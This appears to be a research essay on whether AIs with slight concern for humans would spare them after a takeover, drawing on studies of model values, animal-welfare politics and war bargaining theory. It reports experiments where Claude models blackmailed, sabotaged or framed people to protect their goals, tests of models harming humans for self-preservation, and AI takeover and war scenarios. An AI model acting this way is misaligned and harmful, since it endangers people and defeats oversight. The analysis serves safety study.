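Newer models have had less testing on this point. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it has them rank prominent people, companies and countries instead of comparing human lives with AIs.

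Models resemble each other even more clearly in their mistakes. In one set of test results from 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that this trend is stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

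AI systems also make similar predictions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 models estimated how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe. The median estimate was 10%, and nine tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts.

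AIs could share beliefs without sharing values, but the shared beliefs would still affect a merger. AIs that made the same predictions would have little to bet on, so an AI that cared about humans would be less likely to lose weight in the merged goals through bad forecasts. They would also be more likely to miss the same errors. If one AI designed shelters that would fail after a century, the others might overlook the flaw.

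AI models often disagree when values conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) tested 12 models from four companies on more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile aims. In one, a user wanted an exciting story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 of the requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency.

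The researchers designed these requests to be difficult, so the figures overstate how often models disagree in ordinary use. The figures are also compatible with the finding that utilities converge, because models can agree that saving a life is better than receiving money and still disagree about when to respect someone's foolish request. If future AIs followed this pattern, they might agree more about keeping humans alive than about how humans should live.

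Models from one company can also differ greatly in how strongly they avoid harming people. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) tests whether models will harm humans to preserve themselves, and counts their transgressions. In the basic version of the test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B committed none, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged about 25.

### Change through reflection and training

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. This is a rough analogy to AIs reflecting on their goals. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted new instructions, tried them in test conversations, and then adopted them or stopped. Its task was to make itself happier, to make itself better, or to pursue an aim of its own choice. Each model did each task three times, for a total of 54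 runs.

Every model included clarity, curiosity and honesty as values in most of its runs. Every model except GPT-4o did the same with helpfulness, which GPT-4o included in four of its nine runs. Care and empathy were much more common in GPT-4o's prompts than in those of the other models. No model included deception, harm or the pursuit of power as a value.

The prompts seldom mentioned people in general. Across all runs, 2,131 distinct sentences referred to the user and 187 to humans or humanity. On average, models mentioned the user in 99% of their prompts when the task was to make a better version of themselves, and in 31% when it was to become happier. References to humans did not decline in the same way.

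The models also described humans differently. Claude models described them as partners whose autonomy AI should respect, xAI's Grok-4 as people who would benefit from a mission of progress, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as potential victims to protect. AIs that acted on these descriptions might pursue different outcomes for humanity. But the models changed only their instructions, not the underlying networks, so a value missing from the prompt could still have influenced their behavior.

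Developers can change the networks themselves, and experiments at Anthropic suggest that some concern for people can spread well beyond the situations used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could protect its goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things 22% of the time.

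Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked equally well. Training on these conversations also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, while the benefits of training on dilemmas like those in the original test carried over less well.

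In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through further training by trial and error. But that further training rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the benefits would survive training that rewarded ruthlessness.

If every developer used methods like these, the training could lead many AI systems to care about humans. So far the evidence comes from one company's models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that the methods may work differently on other models. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Its good behaviour depended partly on playing a particular character, and an AI that had taken power might stop playing it.

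### Competition between differently misaligned AIs

AIs with different faults might serve people well together even if none would alone. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove this for a person who consults several AIs before acting. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions is close to the person's own.

They give the example of a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. The table adds numbers to this example by having each AI value its sponsor's drug at 3 more than the benefit to the patient.

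| | Drug 1 | Drug 2 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Value to company 1's AI | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Value to company 2's AI | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Value to company 3's AI | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Average of the three AIs | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Two of the three AIs prefer that the doctor prescribe the wrong drug. Averaging their preferences cancels the biases, so drug 2 ranks highest, as it does for the patient.

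The doctor doesn't need to calculate this average. If the AIs withheld information and she was about to choose badly, her loss would be a weighted average of the AIs' gains and losses. So at least one AI would also be better off if she learned the truth, and it could tell her. Collina and colleagues prove that if one perfectly aligned AI could lead her to the best choice, the competing AIs will too, once none of them can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They reach similar results for a person who reasons less strategically, and for one who tests all the AIs and then uses only the best.

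The condition may be easier to meet when there are many AIs. If developers all aim at the same human values and miss in random directions, the errors tend to cancel. Averaging 100 independent errors of equal size reduces the error to about a tenth. But if those errors were as correlated as the forecasting errors above, averaging would reduce it by only about 12%. People would benefit most if the AIs shared a concern for humans but distorted it in unrelated ways.

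In one experiment, Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rephrased versions of the same instructions. A weighted mix of these judgments was closer to the model's judgments under the original instructions than those from any single rephrasing. A 2026 version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* extends this to opinion polls, where a mix of models' answers often came closer to people's answers than any one model's did. It also reports simulations in which competition did not always help when no mix came close to what the person wanted.

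The result depends on power that humans would lose in a takeover. The doctor decides what to prescribe and which AIs to consult, so the AIs have to compete to influence her. If AIs controlled the hospitals, they could treat patients as they liked and would gain nothing by persuading her.

A merger would still combine the AIs' utility functions, but it would weight them by each AI's power instead of using the weights that make the biases cancel. If company 1's AI had 80% of the weight and the others had 10% each, the three drugs would score 7.4, 7.3 and 6.3, and the successor would give patients drug 1.

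The AIs in the example also care about patients more than about their sponsors. But if paperclip, thumbtack and staple AIs each care slightly about humans, no weighted average of their goals resembles what a person wants. Their successor might keep humans alive if the small preferences added up to more than c, but it would put almost all of its resources into office supplies.

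## How weak concern for other species fares in human decisions

People hold nearly all the power over other animals and care only slightly about most of them, much as B does about humans. How people have treated animals shows what a slight preference can achieve against stronger goals. It is also the evidence for Christiano's claim, part of his wider argument about kindness, that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of weaker creatures.

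### More than a millionth

The world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, so a millionth of it was about $105 million. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, a single charity, spends more than twice that in a year, mostly on cats and dogs. Conservation gets far more. The UN Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026* puts investment in nature-based solutions at $220 billion, or about 2,000 millionths of the world economy. These projects protect or restore ecosystems, often to deal with a human problem such as flooding.

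Much of this money would be spent even if nobody cared about animals. A government might replant a mangrove forest, for example, only to shield a town from storms. But even if only one dollar in a thousand were spent for the animals' own sake, the total would still be about two millionths.

Governments have also designated roughly 17% of the world's land as protected areas. They have tended to choose high, steep or remote places that farmers wanted least, and some reserves get little protection in practice.

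Christiano's claim therefore holds as he stated it. One reader objected that it offers little comfort, because people devote far more to goals that conflict with what animals want, such as eating meat, cheese and eggs. Humans kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. Finance shows the same imbalance. UNEP counts $7.3 trillion that directly harms nature and $220 billion that protects it, a ratio of about 30 to 1 according to Down To Earth's *Every US dollar invested in protecting nature is matched by $30 spent*. The ELD Initiative's summary, *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, says about $4.9 trillion of the harmful finance is private, concentrated in sectors such as utilities, industry and energy. The reader concluded that a small kind term in an AI's utility function proves nothing until someone shows that the other terms don't outweigh it.

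This danger depends on how much people must give up to avoid the harm, so the 30 to 1 ratio is a poor measure of it. Hardly anyone invests in a power station to harm nature, and an electricity company would usually accept a harmless site if it were just as good. Sparing whales now means giving up very little, because other products have replaced whale oil, but sparing chickens means giving up cheap meat.

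The objection is better understood as a warning about c, the share of resources that an AI loses by sparing humans. If the AI could gain something by mistreating humans, treating them well means losing that gain too. If B would give up a millionth of everything for humans but could gain a thousandth by using them in a way they hated, its kindness would be a thousand times too weak to stop it.

Another reader thought Christiano overestimated human kindness, because people can have none for those they don't count as their own. The same family may pay thousands of dollars for a dog's operation and eat pork that evening. An average across all animals doesn't show this difference. An AI that inherited this pattern could give a great deal to a few favourite people and nothing to the rest.

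### Voters and farm animals

Large majorities of voters in two American states have backed laws that give farm animals more space. Massachusetts passed Question 3 in 2016 with 78% of the vote, and California passed Proposition 12 in 2018 with 63%. The laws ban the sale of pork from farms that keep pregnant sows in crates too small to turn around in, and they also cover eggs and veal. A typical crate measures 2 feet by 7, or 14 square feet, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a campaign fact sheet from Animal Wellness Action and Center for Humane Economy. California requires 24 square feet.

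In September 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a broader measure that would have required all farms to meet organic animal welfare standards within 25 years and applied the same standards to imports. Switzerland had already banned battery cages for hens and limited how many animals a farm could keep, so the animals had less to gain than in America. The government opposed the measure, and other opponents warned that it would make animal products 20 to 40% more expensive.

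The location of the farms may also have mattered. California and Massachusetts raise very few pigs, so most of the producers who had to change their practices lived in states such as Iowa and had no vote. Swiss farmers lived among the voters and campaigned hard. Three votes are too few to show which of these differences decided the results.

The American laws have survived repeated lawsuits. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's constitutional challenge to Proposition 12. It has since declined to hear the meat processor Triumph Foods' challenge to the Massachusetts law, ending the case, according to *AG Campbell Secures Final Victory In Triumph Foods Lawsuit* (2026), a statement by the state's attorney general.

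A federal court dismissed most of Triumph's claims against California on 13 July 2026 but let one go forward (Neeley 2026, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*). That claim concerns an exception that lets federally inspected slaughterhouses in California, but not those in other states, sell pork on their premises that doesn't meet the standard. In the earlier case, a court struck down the identical exception in the Massachusetts law but left the ban on sales in place.

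The federal government has also sued states over their egg laws. In October 2026, a judge dismissed its case against Michigan because the government lacked standing, the right to bring the case (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). The judge did not decide whether the law was valid. Another judge refused to dismiss the case against California but let the state appeal on the same question of standing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*.

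Congress came closer to undoing the pork rules. The House passed a farm bill with a provision called Save Our Bacon, which would have cancelled California's rule for pigs raised elsewhere. Negotiators from both chambers left the provision out of the text they released on 6 December 2026 (Cameron, 2026, *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*). Congress has until 11 December to pass that text.

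Some farmers had joined the campaign against the provision. Joe Maxwell, who raises pigs in Missouri, says in *If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market* (Moynihan, 2026) that he earns about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. The voters who created this market may have cared only slightly about pigs, but Maxwell now has a strong financial reason to defend their decision.

### Why people ban what they buy

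People who vote for these laws often buy the products the laws forbid. In 2008, 63% of California voters supported an earlier ban on small cages for hens, at a time when 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought came from such cages (Lusk, *Why don't people vote like they shop*). Economists call this difference between votes and purchases the vote-buy gap. Cage-free eggs sold for about $1 more per dozen, a 56% premium in the supermarket data that Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite. They made up only 14% of California's egg consumption, according to retail data in an NC State newsletter (2022).

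The gap could arise even if everyone understood the choice perfectly. Californians eat about 300 eggs each a year, roughly what one hen lays. If cage-free eggs cost an extra $1 per dozen, a shopper who switches to them pays $25 more a year and frees one hen. If she values a hen's freedom at a ten-thousandth of a cent a year, switching costs her far more than it is worth to her. A ban would also cost her $25 a year, but it would free all 40 million hens that supply the state, which she values at $40. So she buys cage eggs and votes to ban them. Small preferences add up in this way for any public good, provided that a rule makes everyone contribute.

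A less flattering explanation is that people can vote for the hens without expecting to pay for it, since one vote almost never changes the result of a state election. Shoppers pay the higher price every time. In *Why don't we vote like we shop*, Lusk recalls that his colleague Glynn Tonsor compared the 2008 vote to an unfunded mandate, because voters ordered farmers to adopt methods that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for.

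*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested the gap in a laboratory, using real food and real money. Participants chose between snacks, some of which contained eggs from caged hens, and then voted on whether to ban the snacks made with those eggs. The gap appeared there too, as people voted to ban the kind of snack they had just chosen. Because the same participants did both within a short time, the gap is harder to dismiss as a difference between the people who vote and the people who shop.

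The researchers also varied the conditions to test several explanations. They found some support for the idea that shoppers mistakenly think they already buy cage-free eggs, and for a bandwagon effect, in which people follow what they expect others to do. But *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, the thesis version of the study, reports no strong evidence for any explanation.

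Some support for a ban on cages remains when people consider prices. Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?* describes a study of how much cheaper eggs would have to become before people would vote to remove such a ban. People who knew more accurately how many animals live on industrial farms wanted larger savings. Vegetarians accepted smaller ones, probably because they eat more eggs.

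The implications for AIs depend on why people vote for bans. If they do so because a rule makes everyone contribute, AIs with weak concern for humans could gain from a merger in the same way. If they do so because a single vote seems to have no consequences, the comparison is less encouraging. B holds a tenth of the power, so it knows that insisting on human survival will affect the deal and may require a concession.

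### Europe's promise to hens

Even a popular and inexpensive reform can take years. In the European Union, campaigners began a petition called End the Cage Age in 2018 and collected about 1.4 million signatures. In June 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, said that by the end of 2023 it would propose phasing out cages for all the animals the petition covered. It missed the deadline, and the petition's organisers sued.

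The Commission argued in court that its timetable was indicative, not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*. On 25 November 2026 the court ruled against it, holding that as long as the Commission still intends to act, it must publish a new timetable when the old one expires. But the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) stresses that the ruling doesn't require a ban. The Commission remains free to change its mind, and the institute fears that it may avoid giving dates when it answers future petitions.

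In July 2026, the Commission published a strategy that promised new welfare rules for laying hens and broilers (chickens raised for meat) by the end of the year, and for pigs by July 2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) notes that the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits. The institute also found no mention of the revised standards in the Commission's work programme for 2027.

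*EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (FarmingUK, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that leaked draft rules for poultry would raise production costs by only about 0.3 euro cents per egg. A third of the increase would come from ending the killing of male chicks. About 330 million die each year because they will never lay eggs. Someone who eats 300 eggs a year would pay less than a euro more. Even so, the draft would give existing farms 12 years to convert, so the last cages might not disappear until 2040, more than two decades after the petition began. Cages held 135.2 million hens in 2025, just over a third of the EU's flock.

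Average costs don't show how unevenly the burden falls. A consumer would barely notice the higher price, but a farmer with 100,000 caged hens would have to build new housing or close. That farmer has a much stronger reason to lobby than any one of the 1.4 million people who signed the petition. In The European's *How the EU abandoned its cage ban promise* (2026), campaigners blame the delay on lobbying by the livestock industry, though they are describing their own opponents.

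### Whales and the vaquita

In 1982 many countries with a weak interest in whales outvoted a few with a strong interest in hunting them. The International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7 to set catch limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes, three quarters of those cast. Most of the countries in favour had no whaling industry. The Seychelles proposed the moratorium, and its vote counted as much as Japan's or the Soviet Union's.

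Any member could lodge an objection to the rule and keep hunting. Norway did so and still hunts. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under an exemption for scientific research and left the organisation in 2019. In recent years, commercial whalers have killed roughly a thousand whales a year or fewer, compared with more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s.

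The moratorium was only partly responsible for this decline. Whalers had already destroyed most of the populations they depended on, and vegetable oils and petroleum had replaced whale oil, so countries had much less to give up by 1982 than they would have had in 1930. The vote also succeeded partly because a powerful country supported it. If votes had been weighted by economic or military power, as they probably would be in a merger of AIs, the Seychelles would have had almost no influence.

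The vaquita, a small porpoise found only in the northern Gulf of California, has fared worse. Biologists estimated about 570 in 1997 and about 30 in 2016. A search in 2024 found six to eight, though it did not cover everywhere they might live. Nobody hunts vaquitas, but they drown in nets set for shrimp and for the totoaba, a large fish whose dried swim bladder can sell in China for tens of thousands of dollars a kilogram.

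In 2015 Mexico banned most of these nets for two years and set aside about $70 million to compensate fishing communities. That is $35 million a year, or about a third of one millionth of the world economy. The government later made the ban permanent, but poachers kept fishing. In 2022 the Mexican navy began sinking concrete blocks with hooks that snag nets. This simple measure may have been the most effective, as illegal fishing in the most important part of the vaquita's range dropped by roughly 90%.

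Of these animals, the vaquita's situation is most like that of humans during an AI's industrial expansion. Fishing kills it as a side effect, and many people would gladly make the sacrifices needed to save it. Their preference has not protected it because they do not control the fishing boats.

### What the successes have in common

| Case | What the change takes | Main opponents | Is there a binding rule? | Result so far |
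|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork in California and Massachusetts | Somewhat dearer pork | Producers, mostly in other states | Yes, on everything sold in the state | Laws in force |
| Swiss farm animals | Prices up 20 to 40%, according to opponents | Swiss farmers and the government | No, voters rejected it | No change |
| Hens in the EU | About 0.3 cents per egg | Producers who use cages | Not yet | Three years late |
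| Whales | Little, once other oils existed | A few whaling countries | Yes, but countries can opt out | Far fewer killed |
| Vaquita | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Poachers and some local fishers | Yes, but hard to enforce | Almost extinct |

It helps if protecting a species requires little of people, but that is not enough, since the vaquita and the EU's hens both needed very little. Wide sympathy is not enough either, because people on every continent wanted the vaquita to survive. The successful measures also had a rule that bound people who didn't care, and their opponents either couldn't vote or were too few to block the vote. These are only five cases, all well known because campaigners fought over them, so they suggest which factors matter but can't show how much each one does.

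A merger between AIs would have some of the features that helped other species. Human survival would take a tiny share of resources, and a successor that wanted humans alive would enforce its rule everywhere, so no factory could opt out as Norway did and no poacher could evade it. If A is merely indifferent, there would also be no organised opponent. If the AIs race instead of merging, humans would be more like the vaquita, whose survival depends on every boat obeying the rule.

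Widespread concern is the feature a merger is least certain to have. The whaling vote needed support from 24 countries, but a merger might include only one AI that cares about humans. Without a majority, that AI would have to bargain for what it wants.

### Where the comparison fails

The treatment of farm animals is worse evidence about AIs than it first appears, because people use the animals for meat, milk and eggs. Human bodies would probably not be similarly useful to an AI, which could get energy from the Sun and material from other planets. An AI might therefore lack the kind of stronger, harmful motive that outweighs people's kindness to chickens. Wild animals are a closer match in this respect, but humans compete with them for land. An AI that could leave the Earth would have less reason to compete with humans for land.

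An AI could still find a use for people or for something like them, as Consensus-1 did for the approving creatures it bred in *AI 2027*. Farm chickens are a parallel case, because humans want them to exist but the chickens have gained little from it. More than 20 billion are alive at any time, far more than there would be if nobody wanted anything from them, and humans have bred them to grow so fast that many can hardly walk.

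Animals also cannot explain what they want. People who sympathise with hens have to infer what the hens want from their behaviour, and argue about whether a larger cage is good enough. Humans could tell an AI what they want, like the creatures in Christiano's example. But hens have not suffered mainly because people misunderstood them, so being able to speak might not have helped them much.

People also sympathize more with animals that resemble them or charm them. Whales appeal to people because they sing, and vaquitas because their faces seem to smile, but few people donate to protect parasitic worms. An AI trained on human writing might find people familiar in a similar way, or it might have no such reaction to anything.

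Humans have also had time to reconsider their decisions about animals. After decades of slaughter, there were still whales left to protect in 1982, and campaigners who lose a vote can try again. An AI might decide only once, perhaps within a month, whether to delay its expansion for the sake of people. If concern for humans took as long to influence that decision as concern for hens has taken in Europe, the AI would have decided long before the concern had any effect.

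## War compared with merger for the party that cares

A merger can protect humans only if the AIs choose it over fighting. The leading theory of why wars happen, which comes from the study of states, suggests that two rational AIs should usually prefer a deal. It also explains why they might fight anyway. Human survival would then depend mostly on which AI won.

### Why a deal should beat a war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides want. He imagines two people bargaining over $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better than a fight. The losses from fighting create this range of possible deals, so a more destructive war leaves more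 room for agreement.

Fearon's argument needs three assumptions. Each side must have some true probability of winning, even if neither knows what it is. Neither side can prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. And the sides must be able to divide whatever they are fighting over.

The philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this model to a conflict between AIs and people, and measures the damage as a share of the prize. His version also works for A and B, the two AIs from the opening example. Suppose a war between them would destroy 20% of all resources. A's 90% chance of winning the remaining 80% is worth 72% of the original total, and B's 10% chance is worth 8%. Both AIs therefore gain from any deal that gives B between 8% and 28%.

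Goldstein warns that the model fails when one side is vastly stronger, as people are when they step on an anthill. If A could crush B without suffering noticeable damage, it would gain almost nothing by negotiating. B therefore needs enough power to inflict substantial losses on A in a war.

### Why they might fight anyway

Fearon's first explanation is that the sides disagree about who would win and cannot settle this by talking. If both people in his example were certain of victory, each would value fighting at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. Each also has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan because they thought it would not dare to attack. Japan knew its army was better than Russia thought, but Russia would not have believed Japan's word alone, and revealing the war plan would have helped Russia prepare.

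Goldstein expects such disagreements to be especially common between AIs and humans. The two sides have never fought a war, nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of military victory from its test scores, and each side may interpret the same data differently. A and B would have no previous war to learn from either, but they might interpret evidence more similarly. They could also inspect copies of each other's programs, if they could prove that the copies were genuine. In one online discussion, a participant proposed that rival AIs fight over 1% of the universe, or simulate a war, and bind themselves to accept the result. Another replied that AIs too poorly informed to avoid a war might also fail to agree on a procedure for sharing information.

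Better information can make war more likely. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. If A inspected B's program and found that B would break any agreement, A would have a stronger reason to attack.

Fearon's second explanation is that a deal may be better for both sides, but neither can trust the other to keep it. Two gunslingers may both prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. The problem also arises when one side is growing stronger, because it will be able to demand better terms later. The weakening side may attack while it still has a good chance of winning, as German leaders considered doing in 1914 because they feared Russia's growth.

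Power could shift much faster between AIs. Goldstein notes that new abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and that AIs may improve themselves. If A expected B to become ten times stronger next month, A might attack today. A completed merger removes this motive, because neither AI remains to outgrow the other. Powell shows that states may also go to war because deterring an enemy forever would take more resources than trying to eliminate it. A merger removes this motive too, because the AIs no longer need to maintain defences against each other.

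The transfer of power during a merger could itself cause a war. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. But Fearon argues that this problem leads to war only if the sides cannot make concessions small enough to keep each one from sharply changing the odds of victory. This supports the gradual handover described earlier, in which each of 100 transfers barely changes what either AI could win by stopping.

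The ability to make binding commitments could also start a war, according to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk). Suppose two AIs can each build a successor that will always demand 60% of a resource. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, the successors together demand 120% of the resource and fight.

The center, which studies how to prevent conflicts between powerful AIs, is working on a remedy that lets both sides keep their demands. In its example, two AIs are negotiating over a successor's values. One demands 50% and the other 80%, and if the talks fail, one of them will trigger a doomsday device. They could agree beforehand that if the talks fail, they will still try to take over but won't use the device. Such an agreement might save humans even if the AIs never merged.

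Fearon finds his third explanation, that the sides cannot divide what they want, less convincing. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which only one prince could occupy. But states can usually compensate each other with something else or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have for construction contracts. Powell adds that even when the prize is indivisible, some deal is still better than war. The difficulty is getting the loser of the draw to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

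AIs could divide most resources easily. The Earth might be an exception if A wanted to dismantle it and B wanted it whole, but one could compensate the other with galaxies. If they drew lots for it instead, the odds would have to reflect their strength. *Parity Promotes Peace*, a theoretical and laboratory study of conflict, finds that a random draw can replace a fight between opponents of similar strength, but that a much stronger opponent has no reason to agree. Because A is much stronger than B, it would refuse a coin toss, though it might accept the ten-sided die from the earlier example.

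### How likely humans are to survive

Suppose B is the only AI that cares about humans. It has a share s of all power, which is both its weight in a merger and its chance of winning a war. Its caring is proportional, so it would give up a fraction f of whatever it owns to keep humans alive. In a merger, the successor keeps humans if f × s is larger than c. If B wins a war, it owns everything, so it keeps humans as long as f is larger than c.

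The table shows the results when c is one billionth and s is 0.1.

| B's f | Humans' chance in a merger | Humans' chance in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Half a billionth | None | None |
| Five billionths | None | At most 10% |
| One millionth | Nearly certain survival | At most 10% |

The last row uses the opening example's numbers. With an f of five billionths, B would give up only half a billionth of all resources in the merger, half of what human survival requires. Humans would be better off with a war, because B would save them if it won. War is better for humans whenever f is between c and c/s, which here means between one and ten billionths.

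This range is wider when B is weaker, but humans then have less to gain from a war. If B has a thousandth of the power, the range extends from one billionth to one millionth, and a war gives humans at most a 0.1% chance.

Nobody knows what f would be. Suppose it is equally likely to fall in each of the nine tenfold ranges between one trillionth and one thousandth. If B has a tenth of the power, humans survive a merger if f is in the top five ranges, a 56% chance. They have a 10% chance of surviving a war if f is in the top six, or about 7% overall. If B has a thousandth of the power, their chances are 33% in a merger and less than 0.1% in a war. War would give humans a better chance only if there were good reason to think that f lay in or near the range between c and c/s.

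Even then, B would not start a war for humans' sake. A preference worth a few billionths of what B owns cannot make up for the damage a war would do to its main goal, so B would merge and humans would die.

The comparison changes if B's caring is fixed or if other AIs share the preference. The next table uses Nash's rule for the merger. It assumes that the AIs have different main goals, and that those that care want the same thing for humans.

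| Which AIs care | Caring | Merger keeps humans if | Winner of a war keeps humans if | Chance that an AI that cares wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only B | Proportional | f is above c/s | f is above c | s |
| Only B | Fixed | h is above c | h is above c | s |
| All | Proportional | f is above c | f is above c | 100% |
| All N | Fixed | h is above c/N | h is above c | 100% |

If only B cares about humans and its caring is fixed, a merger is never worse for humans than a war, because B's h is the same in both and in a war B also has to win. This result depends on the merger using Nash's rule. Under a weighted sum, an AI with a tenth of the weight needs an h above 9c for its preference to survive the merger, so war gives humans a better chance when h is between c and 9c.

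If all the AIs care proportionally, a merger and a war have the same threshold, because the AIs together own as much as the winner of a war would. Humans survive in both cases if f is above c, unless the fighting kills them.

When both AIs care about humans by a fixed amount, a merger can save humans even if neither AI would save them after winning a war. Suppose A and B would each give up to 0.6c to keep humans alive. Human survival is a public good for them, so in a merger these amounts add up to 1.2c and humans live. After a war, the winner would still give up only 0.6c, so humans would die whichever AI won.

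### Deaths from the fighting and hostile AIs

The war figures so far leave out the chance that the fighting kills everyone. The Redwood Research notes include a guess that, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of all people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. That guess is for takeovers in general, and a war between two superhuman AIs could be worse.

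If only B cares about humans, a 5% risk that the fighting causes human extinction lowers humans' chance of survival from 10% to 9.5%, and a 50% risk lowers it to 5%. If every AI cares enough to spare humans after winning, the same risks lower that chance from 100% to 95% and 50%. Avoiding war therefore improves humans' chances most when almost any winner would spare them.

B might do some of the killing itself, because a slight preference for humans would not stop it if mass killing noticeably improved its chance of winning. Redwood Research also notes that with more rogue AIs, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from causing mass deaths, for instance by releasing a pandemic.

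Rules that protect civilians might not help much. Goldstein, drawing on Schelling's work, argues that such limits usually depend on symmetry. Each side spares the other's cities partly to protect its own. If only B cares about humans, A has no human population it wants to protect, so B cannot deter attacks on cities by threatening to respond in kind. The AIs might still agree to spare each other's data centres, which would help people living nearby but not those elsewhere.

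An AI might also want humans dead. If B is the only one that cares, a hostile AI's victory is no more fatal to humans than an indifferent AI's, though it could involve more suffering. Hostility matters more when most AIs care. Suppose one hostile AI has 20% of the power, and the others care proportionally with an f of one millionth. A war then gives humans an 80% chance of surviving, before counting deaths from the fighting.

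In a merger, the others would give up as much as 0.8 millionths of all resources to keep humans alive. If the hostile AI would give up one millionth of what it owns to be rid of humans, that is 0.2 millionths of all resources, and humans survive. If it would give up a thousandth of what it owns, that is 200 millionths of all resources, enough to compensate the others for abandoning humans. The merger then kills all humans, and a war would have been the better gamble. Greenblatt considers such hostility unlikely.

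### Surrender, bargaining power and human allies

The calculations assume that the loser of a war gets nothing, and in Powell's basic model the winner likewise eliminates the loser. But many real wars end in a settlement, and Goldstein notes that a side may fight a limited war to get better terms. If B were losing, it could offer to surrender its remaining weapons in exchange for A leaving humans alone. Leaving humans alone would take only a billionth of all resources from A, which is indifferent to them. If half of A's victories ended this way and A kept its word, humans' chance of survival would rise from 10% to 55%, not counting deaths from the fighting.

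B would have to want human survival more than anything else it could ask for. With proportional caring and an f of one millionth, that would be true only if B expected to keep more than a thousandth of all resources. If B were badly beaten, it might prefer a few extra galaxies.

B's weight in a merger also need not equal its chance of winning a war. In the example where war destroys 20% of everything, B has a 10% chance of winning but could end up with any weight from 8% to 28%. The f needed for humans to survive the merger falls from 12.5c at a weight of 8% to about 3.6c at 28%. An f of one millionth is far above either figure, so hard bargaining over B's weight would endanger humans only if f was already close to the threshold.

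Caring about humans could make B less likely to win a war. If it refused to use biological weapons or diverted forces to defend cities, its chance of winning might drop from 10% to 5%, which would halve humans' chance in a war. If B's weight in a merger also fell to 5%, its f would have to be above 20c instead of 10c, and an f of one millionth is easily above that. But an AI with only a slight preference for humans has little reason to make such sacrifices.

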